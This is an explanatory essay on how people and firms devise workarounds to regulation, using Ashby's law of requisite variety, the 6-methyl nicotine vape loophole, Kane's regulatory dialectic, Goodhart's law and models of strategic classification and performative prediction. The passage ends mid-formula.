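# How people and firms adapt to regulation, and whether a superhuman regulator could keep up

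## How can control add to the disturbances a regulator faces?

Regulation is the attempt to keep some outcome, such as air pollution or the number of bank failures, within bounds by acting on the people and firms that cause it. Unlike machines, people and firms can find out what the rule is and change what they do in response. A regulator's action to remove one problem can therefore give someone a reason to create another.

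US e-cigarette law is a small, recent example. In February 2021 PuffBar began selling disposable e-cigarettes with synthetic nicotine and claimed that laws on tobacco-derived nicotine did not cover them. Congress then gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over nicotine "from any source", effective April 14, 2022, and makers had to apply to the agency before selling. *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* (Jordt, Jabba and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October 2023 shops were selling Spree Bar, which its vendor advertised as exempt from the application. The paper's chemical analysis detected no nicotine in Spree Bar, but it did detect a compound with the molecular weight of 6-methyl nicotine, which differs from nicotine by a single methyl group and, according to the vendor, produces the same sensation. The federal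 definition still had its 2022 wording when the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US appeals court, quoted it in August 2026.

A regulator is any person, organization or system that tries to keep an outcome within bounds by acting on others, such as a state agency, a platform or an AI system. A regulated agent is a person or firm whose conduct the regulator wants to change and who can choose how to respond. A disturbance is anything that would push the outcome out of bounds if the regulator did nothing. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions open to a system. It is often expressed in bits, using a base-2 logarithm, so eight possible states are three bits. A workaround is a particular response that escapes a rule's effect.

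### Ashby's game

The use of "variety" in this sense comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) reduces regulation to a game for two players. D picks a disturbance, which is a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees that choice and then picks a response, which is a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby's first table has three of each:

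| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can get the outcome *a* every time by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily. Without column γ, row 3 has no *a*, and R can no longer guarantee *b* or *c* either.

The loss is unavoidable because, by assumption, no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table, so different disturbances give different outcomes when the response is fixed. To hold the outcome steady, R must therefore change column every time D changes row. With four columns, R can do this for at most four rows. At the fifth row, R has to reuse a column, which gives a different outcome. So with r rows and c columns, there must be at least r/c different outcomes.

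In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. With one further term, this is the law of requisite variety:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, where E stands for the "essential variables" that the regulator wants to hold steady. K is buffering, the variety that the situation absorbs without the regulator acting. Ashby derived K by letting each outcome appear k times in a column instead of once, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by log k. His example of a passive block is a tortoise's shell, which turns all kinds of bites and blows into much the same slight effect on the tissues inside. He contrasts it with a fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it. In banking, a thick layer of shareholders' capital protects depositors like a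 shell, so they need not care which loans went bad.

Writers often leave out K, the term for buffering. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on AI agents, states that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the environment it controls. Heylighen and Joslyn reject that stronger version of the law in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, using a bacterium as a counterexample. It can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a fairly complex environment. Leaving out K matters because a regulator that cannot learn more responses may still be able to add buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively.

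### When the other player can add rows

Suppose a regulator has four responses to eight disturbances, with no buffering. V(D) is 3 bits and V(R) is 2, so V(E) is at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which means at least two outcomes however well the regulator chooses its responses. If the regulator then issues a new rule, and regulated agents answer it with eight further disturbances, there are sixteen disturbances and V(D) is 4 bits. The minimum V(E) rises to 2 bits, or four outcomes, so the regulator has less control than before it issued the rule. Counting the new rule as a fifth response doesn't lower this minimum, because 16/5 is 3.2 and the number of outcomes has to be whole.

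The result depends on how many new disturbances the rule provokes. Two would have left the floor unchanged, because ten rows divided by five columns is still two. Three would have raised it. This is why the replacement rate matters in formal models of the problem. It is the average number of new workarounds that appear because one was closed.

Control cannot add disturbances in Ashby's own game, because the table is "first assumed to be given". It represents the hard external world, where a disturbance such as a cold draught does not adapt to the thermostat. With a fixed table, the floor is the same whether D, the source of disturbances, is hostile or random, because the calculation already counts every row that D might play. Hostility starts to matter when D can add rows. Regulated people and firms can do this by reading the rule, finding conduct it does not restrict, and switching to that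 conduct. The order of play also differs. Ashby's regulator, R, moves second, knowing D's move, and finishes acting before the outcome begins to form, whereas a legislature moves first and in public. The economist Edward Kane based an account of financial regulation on the resulting alternation of rule and response.

One could object that the 2022 law added no rows to the table and only gave sellers a reason to play one they had been ignoring. According to *What are nicotine analogs?*, a page by the American anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, cigarette companies began research on such compounds as early as the 1970s, and Philip Morris had a Nicotine Analog Program. Ashby's framework allows for that reading, since one can always redraw D to include whatever turns out to disturb. But then V(D) was larger from the start than anyone had supposed, and a regulator who counted only the rows in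 use was too optimistic. In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how R could simplify the game if D, "for some reason", never plays a certain row, but a new rule can remove that reason.

To add variety, a workaround must also come on top of the old conduct. Sellers of nicotine vapes did not all switch to the new compound, which would only have replaced one disturbance with another. Carrier Management (2024) reported that when Altria was warning the FDA about 6-methyl nicotine, it and British American Tobacco had already lost substantial US sales to disposables with ordinary nicotine, which were being sold illegally without FDA authorization. *Introduction of nicotine analogue-containing oral pouch products in the United States* (Jordt and Jabba, 2024) found that the compound had spread to another kind of product by August 2024, with two brands of oral pouches advertising it. The 2022 law brought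 synthetic nicotine under the same procedure as any other nicotine, but it also left the FDA with more kinds of product to deal with than Congress had in mind.

Regulation is harder still when the regulator learns of disturbances late. A thermostat responds to a cold flask placed in a water bath only after the water has begun to cool, and Ashby showed that a regulator that gets its information from the error itself can never be perfect. An agency that learns of a workaround from sales figures is in a similar position.

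To act earlier, the regulator would need some model of how regulated agents will respond. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators is a model of the system it regulates. Their proof assumes that the system's statistics stay roughly constant, but agents who adapt to rules tend to change them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the proof covers only some good regulators. They prove a revised theorem that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial.

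### What the law does not show

A regulator with a few rules need not lose to a population with many tricks, because the law counts only differences that affect the outcome, and one response may deal with many disturbances.

In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. Two drinks are enough for three guests because the sherry column contains the same outcome twice, which the condition on the table rules out. The whisky adds to the butler's variety but suits none of the guests.

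*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that Ashby's law depends heavily on how one counts disturbances, and treats the way of counting as the key assumption that any real application has to satisfy. Nicotine and 6-methyl nicotine are two disturbances under a rule that names a molecule, but one under US drug law, which covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Jordt and colleagues suggest that the FDA could use that law against Spree Bar.

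*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues more generally that a regulator capable of a large-scale response can counter large-scale disturbances with only a coarse description of them. The body works at several scales in this way. Skin protects against almost everything, clotting and inflammation respond to many injuries, and adaptive immune responses target particular pathogens.

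A regulator may have a broad response available and not use it. According to Truth Initiative, the FDA still does not regulate nicotine analogues as either tobacco products or drugs, although Indiana has banned their sale and California and Denver include them in limits on flavours. A rule broad enough to cover every substitute may also restrict many things that nobody wanted to stop.

In Ashby's terms, a regulator succeeds when every outcome falls inside an acceptable set. The number of outcomes doesn't measure harm, since four tolerable outcomes are better than two that include a disaster.

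### Five kinds of response

Regulated agents reach their workarounds by different routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Evasion is breaking a rule and hiding it. An importer who brought in unauthorized vapes under a false customs description would be evading the law. Avoidance keeps within the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In 1989 Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the licence plate. According to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, the easiest way around the ban was to buy a second car with a different last digit. Most of these extra cars were used and had high emissions. Davis (2008), using data from the city's monitoring stations, found no evidence that the ban had improved air quality.

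Regulatory arbitrage means moving or relabelling an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it. When the FDA acted against most flavours in cartridge-based e-cigarettes in January 2020, it left disposable devices alone, and flavours moved to them. *An Assessment of Vape Shop Products in California* cites data showing that sales of fruit- and candy-flavoured disposables grew by 290% between February 2020 and November 2021, to 6.46 million devices a month, though some of that growth might have happened without the FDA's action. Gaming means improving a measured quantity without improving what it is supposed to measure, as when a school drills its pupils on old exam papers and they learn little else. Regulation-induced innovation is a new product, technique or organisation created because a rule made the old one costly. One example is Spree Bar, whose vendor advertised savings on nicotine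 taxes as well as the exemption from FDA review.

The kinds overlap. Spree Bar is both an innovation and a means of avoidance, if its vendor has read the law correctly. Jordt and colleagues think the vendor has misread it, and if a court agreed, the sales would have been breaches of the law from the start.

### A single controller

Ashby argued from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He left the claim to be tested later. The figure seems too low for a ruler with a state apparatus, because it treats the dictator as one man taking in news and giving orders and ignores the officials who act for him.

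The underlying worry about channel capacity is sounder. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can carry only 576,000 bits a day between them, so he cannot achieve complete regulation, and neither could a cleverer general with the same signallers.

A superhuman controller in the general's place, a single body governing a whole society, could have far more than one man-power at its disposal, and it might spot the loopholes in a draft rule before anyone else did. Ashby's law would still bind it, because the law is a theorem about arrangements in a table, and Ashby stressed that no new device could overturn it. But the theorem doesn't fix the size of any of its terms.

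*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that anyone needs in order to be in control: requisite variety, the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals align well enough with those of the whole. The paper counts both physical power and how often a system can intervene as part of its variety. Greater intelligence would presumably improve some of these much more than others. Meanwhile the regulated agents, many with their own AI systems, would keep reading the rules and adding disturbances. It is unclear whether one controller, however able, could add responses and buffering faster than the society under it added disturbances.

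## Why do people and firms answer a rule with something new?

The number of disturbances a society adds depends on what its rules leave open and whether anyone gains by using the opening. Legislators pass a rule for a purpose, but only its wording binds people, and the purpose and the wording rarely cover exactly the same conduct. Spree Bar's vendor relied on such a gap in the 2022 e-cigarette law.

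### Incomplete law

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, argue that no drafter can remove this gap in advance. They call a law complete if it sets out every relevant application so clearly that a court that knows the facts can apply the words literally. A law can fall short by listing forbidden actions and missing some, as criminal codes do. It can also describe only a harmful outcome and leave the actions open, as in tort law, which makes people pay for damage they cause to others.

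Theft shows how a list of actions goes out of date. When electricity arrived in Germany, some people hooked their homes up to the lines without paying. The law defined theft as taking an asset that belonged to someone else, which had been a fairly complete definition until then. In the late nineteenth century the German Supreme Court decided that electricity was not an asset and acquitted the accused, because stretching the definition by analogy would have broken the principle that there is no punishment without a law. The legislature made taking electricity a separate offence in 1900. English and American courts were more flexible about electricity, but an English court later refused to extend the electricity rulings to the fraudulent use of telephone lines.

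A general law has to cover many people and many kinds of case for a long time, so its drafter would need to foresee every case to make it complete. Lawmakers can get closer to completeness by writing a law for a single case, as American states once did when they incorporated companies one at a time by special bill. These bills suited the companies that obtained them but gave no guidance to anyone else, and allegations of corruption grew as more bills passed. Delaware passed a general incorporation act in 1883, but companies kept asking for special bills to get advantages that the general law did not offer. In 1897 the state amended its constitution to stop the practice.

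A law that describes the harm instead of the actions that cause it is harder to escape by inventing a new action. It also leaves courts to decide what the law covers, usually after the harm has occurred.

Pistor and Xu extrapolate from an economic theory about contracts to argue that every law is incomplete, but they do not prove it. They would call a law complete only if everyone it addresses agreed on its meaning. Almost any law fails that test, including many that nobody tries to get around. Something new can also fall outside a law without being invented to escape it, as electricity did with the law of theft. Incompleteness explains why a gap exists, but someone still has to find it or make a product that falls within it.

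### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Edward Kane's account of financial regulation focuses on people who look for ways around the rules. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane 2011) uses Hegel's terms to describe a cycle that Kane calls the regulatory dialectic. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

A regulator puts a burden on somebody, for example by requiring banks to fund more of their risky loans with shareholders' money. The banks look for ways to reduce that burden. They may move loans into separate entities with a low-risk label, and they lobby for softer rules. After a long delay, and often under the pressure of a crisis, the regulator writes new rules to deal with what the banks have done. The new rules impose burdens of their own, and the banks look for ways to reduce those too.

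Lobbying belongs in the same step as avoidance because it serves the same end. A firm can spend money on getting around a rule or on getting it changed, and many firms do both. Barry and Pollman (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe companies such as Uber and Airbnb that grew huge in legal grey areas and made changing the law a major part of their business plans. Other firms lobby to keep a rule. Kane, in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter from the 1980s, notes that trade associations in finance defended laws that kept competitors out of their markets, even as firms were finding ways around those laws. Some regulated firms may therefore still support a rule that has stopped serving its purpose.

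Lobbyists also work on the text before it becomes law. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, argues that skilled lobbyists put many of the loopholes there, and that the industry then treats them as entitlements. Pistor and Xu deliberately leave this out, assuming that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public. If Kane is right, a drafter with better foresight would remove only some of the loopholes, because others involved in the drafting want to keep the rest.

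Firms and their regulators also adapt at different speeds. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, assumed that the managers of banks and other deposit-taking institutions adapted more efficiently, on average, than the managers of the agencies that regulated them. Kane argued that this difference in speed and skill, the adaptive gap, widens when the environment changes faster and becomes harder to predict, because firms then respond sooner and agencies respond later. Rapid change could therefore overwhelm traditional forms of regulation even if no agency became less competent.

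Agencies slow down just when firms speed up. To explain this, Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, points to agency heads who expect to leave soon and who have to weigh political constraints against the agency's economic interests. Kane adds that an agency is slower to act on an innovation that helps its industry as a whole but shifts business among the firms within it, because some of its constituents will object to whatever it does. By the time the agency decides, the innovation may have many users. A firm facing the same change has the simpler problem of whether it can make money from it.

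Kane's 1981 argument is weaker as evidence than as explanation. He adopted the difference in adaptive efficiency as a hypothesis because it would account for what happened to American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, not because he had timed both sides and found the agencies slower. The gap could also be narrower in industries where products take years to develop or where the regulator has to approve them first.

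Having several regulators can both narrow and widen the gap. Kane thought that overlapping agencies learn faster than a monopoly regulator would, because each tries its own approach to a common problem and loses business to the others if it does badly. Society also doesn't have to depend entirely on one agency's ability to solve problems. But overlap gives firms a choice of regulators, which a single regulator would take away. By Kane's count in 1984, an American deposit institution that was free to choose its location, type of charter and chartering authority could pick from as many as 120 regulatory settings.

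### When a workaround pays

A workaround is worthwhile for a firm only when the burden it avoids is greater than the cost of designing and running it plus the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of being penalized multiplied by the size of the penalty. Firms face this risk with avoidance as well as evasion, because a court may reject a clever reading of the law.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm $2 million over one year. The firm could design a workaround for $0.8 million and run it for $0.3 million. A court has a one-in-ten chance of rejecting the workaround, which would cost the firm $3 million, so the expected penalty is $0.3 million. A second firm can get the finished design for $0.1 million and otherwise faces the same costs.

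| $ million, over one year | Inventor | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Running cost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total cost | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gain if the burden is 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Gain if the burden is 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

At a burden of $1 million, the copier would gain from a workaround but the inventor would not, so a regulator who starts there may see no workaround at all. If the regulator then doubles the burden, someone has a reason to invent one. Even if the regulator soon returns to $1 million, the workaround can persist, because copiers still gain from it and the inventor, having already spent the design money, now compares the burden only with the $0.6 million of running cost and expected penalty.

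Once the design exists, a penalty must be much larger to deter its use. With the burden at $2 million, an expected penalty above $0.9 million would deter the inventor, but deterring the copier would take more than $1.6 million, over five times the original figure.

The payoff also depends on how long the workaround lasts. At a burden of $1 million a year, the inventor breaks even after two years and is $0.4 million ahead after three. At $2 million a year, the inventor recovers the design cost in about seven months, so a legislature that takes two years to close a loophole does little to discourage people from looking for the next one.

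A stricter rule may still leave the regulator much better off if only a few firms can find or use a workaround, because the others comply. The firm can also break the rule. If the expected penalty is $0.5 million, evasion is cheaper than complying or inventing a workaround. If the regulator raises that penalty to $1.5 million, the $1.4 million workaround becomes the cheapest option. Better enforcement against evasion can therefore push firms towards avoidance and innovation. Weak enforcement may be why so many vape sellers went on selling ordinary nicotine illegally and left the new molecule to others.

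Avoiding a rule can also become worthwhile while the rule stays the same. Kane's 1984 paper gives an example in which a law forbids one firm to sell two products, such as bank deposits and insurance. Separate firms can supply both for a total of 10. A single firm could supply them for 8, but avoiding the law would cost it another 3, bringing the total to 11, so no firm sells both. Then new technology cuts the single firm's costs to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2, for a total of 9, and firms start selling both. The law originally cost society 5, of which 2 was forgone savings and 3 was administration and enforcement. It still costs 5, because the 3 continues and firms now spend 2 on avoidance, but it no longer keeps the products apart.

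Economists disagree about what drives financial innovation. Merton Miller argued in *Financial Innovation* (1986) that the major impulses to successful innovations over the previous twenty years had come from regulations and taxes. A standard example is the zero-coupon bond, which pays nothing until it matures. Companies issued these bonds partly for their tax treatment before Congress changed the law in 1982. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the "Generic" Financial-Services Firm*, names technological change as the primary force breaking down the old divisions between financial markets, but Kane was arguing against people who credited deregulation. Existing rules and taxes can supply the motive for an innovation while technology makes it affordable, as in Kane's own example. Miller also expected financial innovation to slow after 1986, but the credit default swaps and securitizations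 in Kane's later papers suggest that it did not.

### How one workaround spreads

In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together until the profit is gone. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, observes that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap this way, because the gap comes from a difference in regulatory costs. In the example above, the hundredth imitator would save as much as the first, unless the regulator reacted.

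An inventor who can sell a workaround has another reason to create it. At a burden of $1 million, the inventor loses $0.4 million by using the workaround alone. Four customers paying $0.1 million each would cover that loss, and a fifth would make the workaround profitable. This is one reason to expect specialist advisers to invent workarounds, even though they may carry none of the burden themselves. Kane's 2012 paper describes a company, Promontory, that earned fees by splitting large deposits among banks so that each piece fell under the limit for federal insurance. More than 3,000 institutions had joined its network.

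Kane concluded from Promontory that authorities are reluctant to roll back an innovation once many people rely on it. If so, the expected penalty for a workaround falls as it spreads, even though wide use attracts attention. The regulator's best chance to act would then come early, when there is the least evidence of harm.

### Why most people still comply

Most people follow most rules most of the time. A theory in which every burden makes people search for an alternative would not predict this. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given what firms stand to gain from it.

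Pollman starts from an earlier answer by Victor Fleischer, whose article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) identified five kinds of constraint: legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political. Some courts can disregard a deal whose only purpose is to escape a rule. Transaction costs arise because the deal with the best legal treatment is seldom the one the parties would otherwise have made, so they have to accept its awkward features. A lawyer may refuse to sign off on an aggressive scheme because it could damage their professional reputation. Managers may think the scheme is wrong, or fear that politicians will retaliate.

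Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, adds two more limits. Firms need a social licence, meaning enough public acceptance to keep operating. Laws and resources also come in bundles, so a company that moves for one lenient law has to take the rest of that country's laws and give up some of what it had at home. American companies faced this kind of choice when they moved their legal home abroad to cut their taxes, which is known as inversion. A paper posted by Competition Policy International argues that inversions are not viable for many firms, and that the wave of them might die down on its own or with only modest tax reform.

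Most of these constraints make a workaround more expensive to design or run, but ethical ones may stop a firm from weighing the costs at all. Kane's 2012 paper compares regulated firms to children. Some children come to prefer following their parents' rules, and then "enforcement problems melt away". Others turn to avoidance and take pride in their own cleverness. The comparison is plausible, but it is an analogy and doesn't show how many firms belong in each group.

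Such habits can also weaken. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces how economics and technology moved a calculating attitude to compliance from the periphery of business to its core. Murray is just as critical of using "regulatory arbitrage" for every kind of legal avoidance, because this encourages the view that all regulation is futile.

The cost of searching for a workaround explains a good deal of compliance, even if conscience plays no part. The inventor in the example knew that $0.8 million would buy a workaround, but real inventors don't know whether their search will succeed. Even at a burden of $2 million, a search with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of $0.7 million (half of $1.4 million), which is less than the $0.8 million it costs, so complying is the better choice. Searching is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about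 57%, or if searching becomes cheaper, as it may with AI. A copier doesn't face this uncertainty, because someone else has already shown that the workaround can succeed. Mexico City's drivers hardly had to search to think of buying a second car.

High compliance is also less reassuring than it sounds, because firms that avoid a rule still count as complying with it. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) predicts that when AI regulation sorts systems by risk, developers will split up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below the thresholds.

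A thousand firms using the same workaround do a great deal of harm but add only one new row to Ashby's table. The number of rows depends on how many people invent workarounds, and there may be very few inventors even where almost everyone would copy them. Most rules probably provoke few new workarounds, because the burden on each person is small or the search for a workaround is too uncertain. New workarounds should appear mostly where a rule costs a few firms a great deal, where advisers can sell one design to many clients, and where technology keeps lowering the cost of avoidance. Finance meets all three conditions, so the replacement rate is likely to be higher there than in most other areas of regulation.

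## What do formal models say about rules that change behaviour?

Kane's regulatory dialectic is a cycle with no stated end. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which the cycle of rule and response ends under certain conditions. These models draw on two warnings from the 1970s, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique, which are easy to confuse.

### Two warnings from the 1970s

Goodhart's law began with an equation that stopped working. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and if it held, the Bank could control the amount of money with interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the equation for broad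 money, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down within a couple of years. Banks were now free to compete for large deposits, and they offered such high interest rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. The equation for narrow money, which mattered less to the Bank, kept working.

Goodhart also found that in other countries, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. In a footnote to a 1975 conference paper, he joked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Lancaster University illustrates Goodhart's law with a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings, only for couples to marry without rings or have children without marrying.

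The British episode is weak evidence by itself, because the Bank of England changed the rules for banks just as it began to rely on the equation, and critics blamed lax monetary policy for the breakdown. The comparison between countries is better evidence. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later work that found that the targeted measure behaved differently from the other measures in each country.

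Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that economists could not reliably forecast the effects of untried policies with equations fitted to past data, as they had been doing. Those equations summarise decisions that people made while expecting the old policy. When the policy changes, people's best decisions change too, so the old equations no longer describe what people do.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output and employment to be higher when inflation is higher. In his model, a seller who sees the price of a product rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so the seller produces somewhat more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

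output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5% (k = 0.5), and people expect inflation of 3%. In years when inflation happens to be 5%, output is 1% above normal, and an economist studying the data would see a dependable trade-off. But a government that then holds inflation at 5% gets the extra output only until people come to expect 5%. k itself can also fall, because sellers who have lived through erratic inflation learn to raise output less when their own price rises.

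Lucas thought short-term forecasts were good and improving, since people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations. He also thought that people's response to an announced and well-understood rule might be predictable from their responses to earlier rules. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast what citizens will do must "take the latter into their confidence". That advice is awkward for a regulator whose citizens want to escape the rule, because announcing a rule also makes it easier to get around.

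*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that helps to separate the two warnings. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose pupils, and parents might respond by buying books that nobody reads. Suppose the school requires 100 books and every family buys exactly 50 more. The count still ranks families as before, but the school's forecast of how many will qualify is badly wrong, which is Lucas's problem without Goodhart's. Now suppose the school correctly foresees that every family with fewer than 100 books will buy enough to own exactly 100. Its forecast is right, but only Goodhart's problem arises, because the school can no longer use the count to tell most of the children apart.

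### Moving the cut-off in advance

A regulator that can foresee how people and firms will respond can allow for this when writing the rule. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The follower can exploit the leader's commitment, but the leader can work out the reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best result.

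Hardt and colleagues applied this to classifiers, which are rules that sort cases into groups such as accepted and rejected. In their model, the leader publishes a classifier, and the follower can then alter a case before submitting it. The follower will do so if acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. The leader wants the final decision to match what the unaltered case deserved.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and there are 100 applicants at each whole-number score. Those with a true score of 60 or more would repay, and the rest would default. Applicants can raise their scores for £100 a point without becoming more creditworthy, and a loan is worth £1,050 to each of them. Everyone up to ten points below the cut-off will therefore pay to reach it.

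| Cut-off | Scores that pay to reach it | Loans to people who default | Gaming costs paid by defaulters | Gaming costs paid by good borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50–59 | 1,000 | £550,000 | £0 |
| 65 | 55–64 | 500 | £400,000 | £150,000 |
| 70 | 60–69 | 0 | £0 | £550,000 |

At a cut-off of 70, the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted. An applicant with a true score of 59 would need eleven more points, which would cost more than the loan is worth. But applicants spend as much on gaming as they did at a cut-off of 60, and all of that spending now comes from people who would have repaid anyway. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) uses a similar game to study how a firm that anticipates gaming might encourage people to become better qualified instead.

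The bank could find the right cut-off from a sample of past applicants whose true scores it knows. It works out who would pay to cross each possible cut-off, counts the resulting mistakes and picks the cut-off with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues proved that this method comes close to the best possible result when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each position has a price and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this condition, moving between any two positions must be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic.

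Hardt and colleagues proved that when the costs of adapting to a rule can take any form, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the regulator knows exactly who deserves to be accepted. The result concerns the worst case, though, and many practical problems may be much easier.

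They also tested their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They rated how much changing each of 15 features would burden a spammer. Removing a link got a high rating, because a spam message may be useless without it, and adding words got a low one. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the ratings were somewhat wrong. However, a formula generated the spammers' responses. The test shows that the method tolerates errors in that formula, but it doesn't show that real spammers follow it.

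A regulator may have no information about how hard its rules are to game. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the regulator learns from how people respond to a series of rules. The paper compares the regulator's losses with those under the best single rule in hindsight, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that rule.

Hiding a rule may not stop people from gaming it. Hardt and colleagues argue that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people can also try to game a rule without knowing it. A loan applicant who has never seen the bank's formula may still open or close credit cards in the hope of a better score.

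### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Predictions can change behaviour even when nobody is trying to game them. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that at least one public forecast will still be correct after people react to it, as long as the outcome stays within bounds and changes continuously with the forecast.

Suppose officials forecast next year's wheat price, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high. The actual price is 225 − 1.25 × the forecast, so a forecast of 120 leads to a price of 75, while a forecast of 100 is exactly right. Officials who know the formula can publish 100 immediately. Officials who don't know it, and publish the latest price as next year's forecast, go from 120 to 75, then to about 131 and then to 61, missing by more each time. If they move the forecast only halfway towards the latest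 price, they go from 120 to 97.5 and then to 100.3.

Continuity matters because there may be no correct forecast when people switch behaviour suddenly. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the route predicted to be fastest becomes congested because many drivers follow the prediction. If there are two roads and all these drivers switch at once, whichever road is predicted to be faster becomes the slower one.

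### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised these problems. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they treat each rule as producing its own data. A rule is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. A rule is optimal if it has the smallest losses when every rule is judged on the data it would produce. A Stackelberg leader would choose the optimal rule. A regulator that keeps refitting its rule to the latest data will reach a stable rule if the process settles.

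The two can differ a good deal. Suppose the bank starts with a cut-off of 60 and knows nothing about gaming. Of the 1,100 borrowers who score exactly 60, 1,000 default, so the bank raises the cut-off to 61. The next group gathers at 61, and the bank raises the cut-off again. When the cut-off reaches 65, 500 of the 1,100 borrowers who score exactly 65 default and 600 repay. Rejecting them all would turn away more good borrowers than bad ones, so the bank stops. Its rule is now stable, but it keeps making 500 bad loans that a cut-off of 70 would prevent.

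An optimal rule may also be worse for the people subject to it. Perdomo and colleagues describe a lender that charges more to borrowers it thinks are risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 70% of a group would default if the lender forecast 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the default rate. A lender that forecasts 70% sees 74% default, raises its forecast, and eventually settles on 75%, which is accurate. But under the squared-error measure in one of the paper's examples, the optimal forecast is about 83%. This forecast raises the default rate to almost 77%, and the lender's error falls because defaults are easier to predict when more of the group defaults. A regulator judged only on its predictions could also have an incentive to make outcomes worse if that made them easier to predict.

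Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

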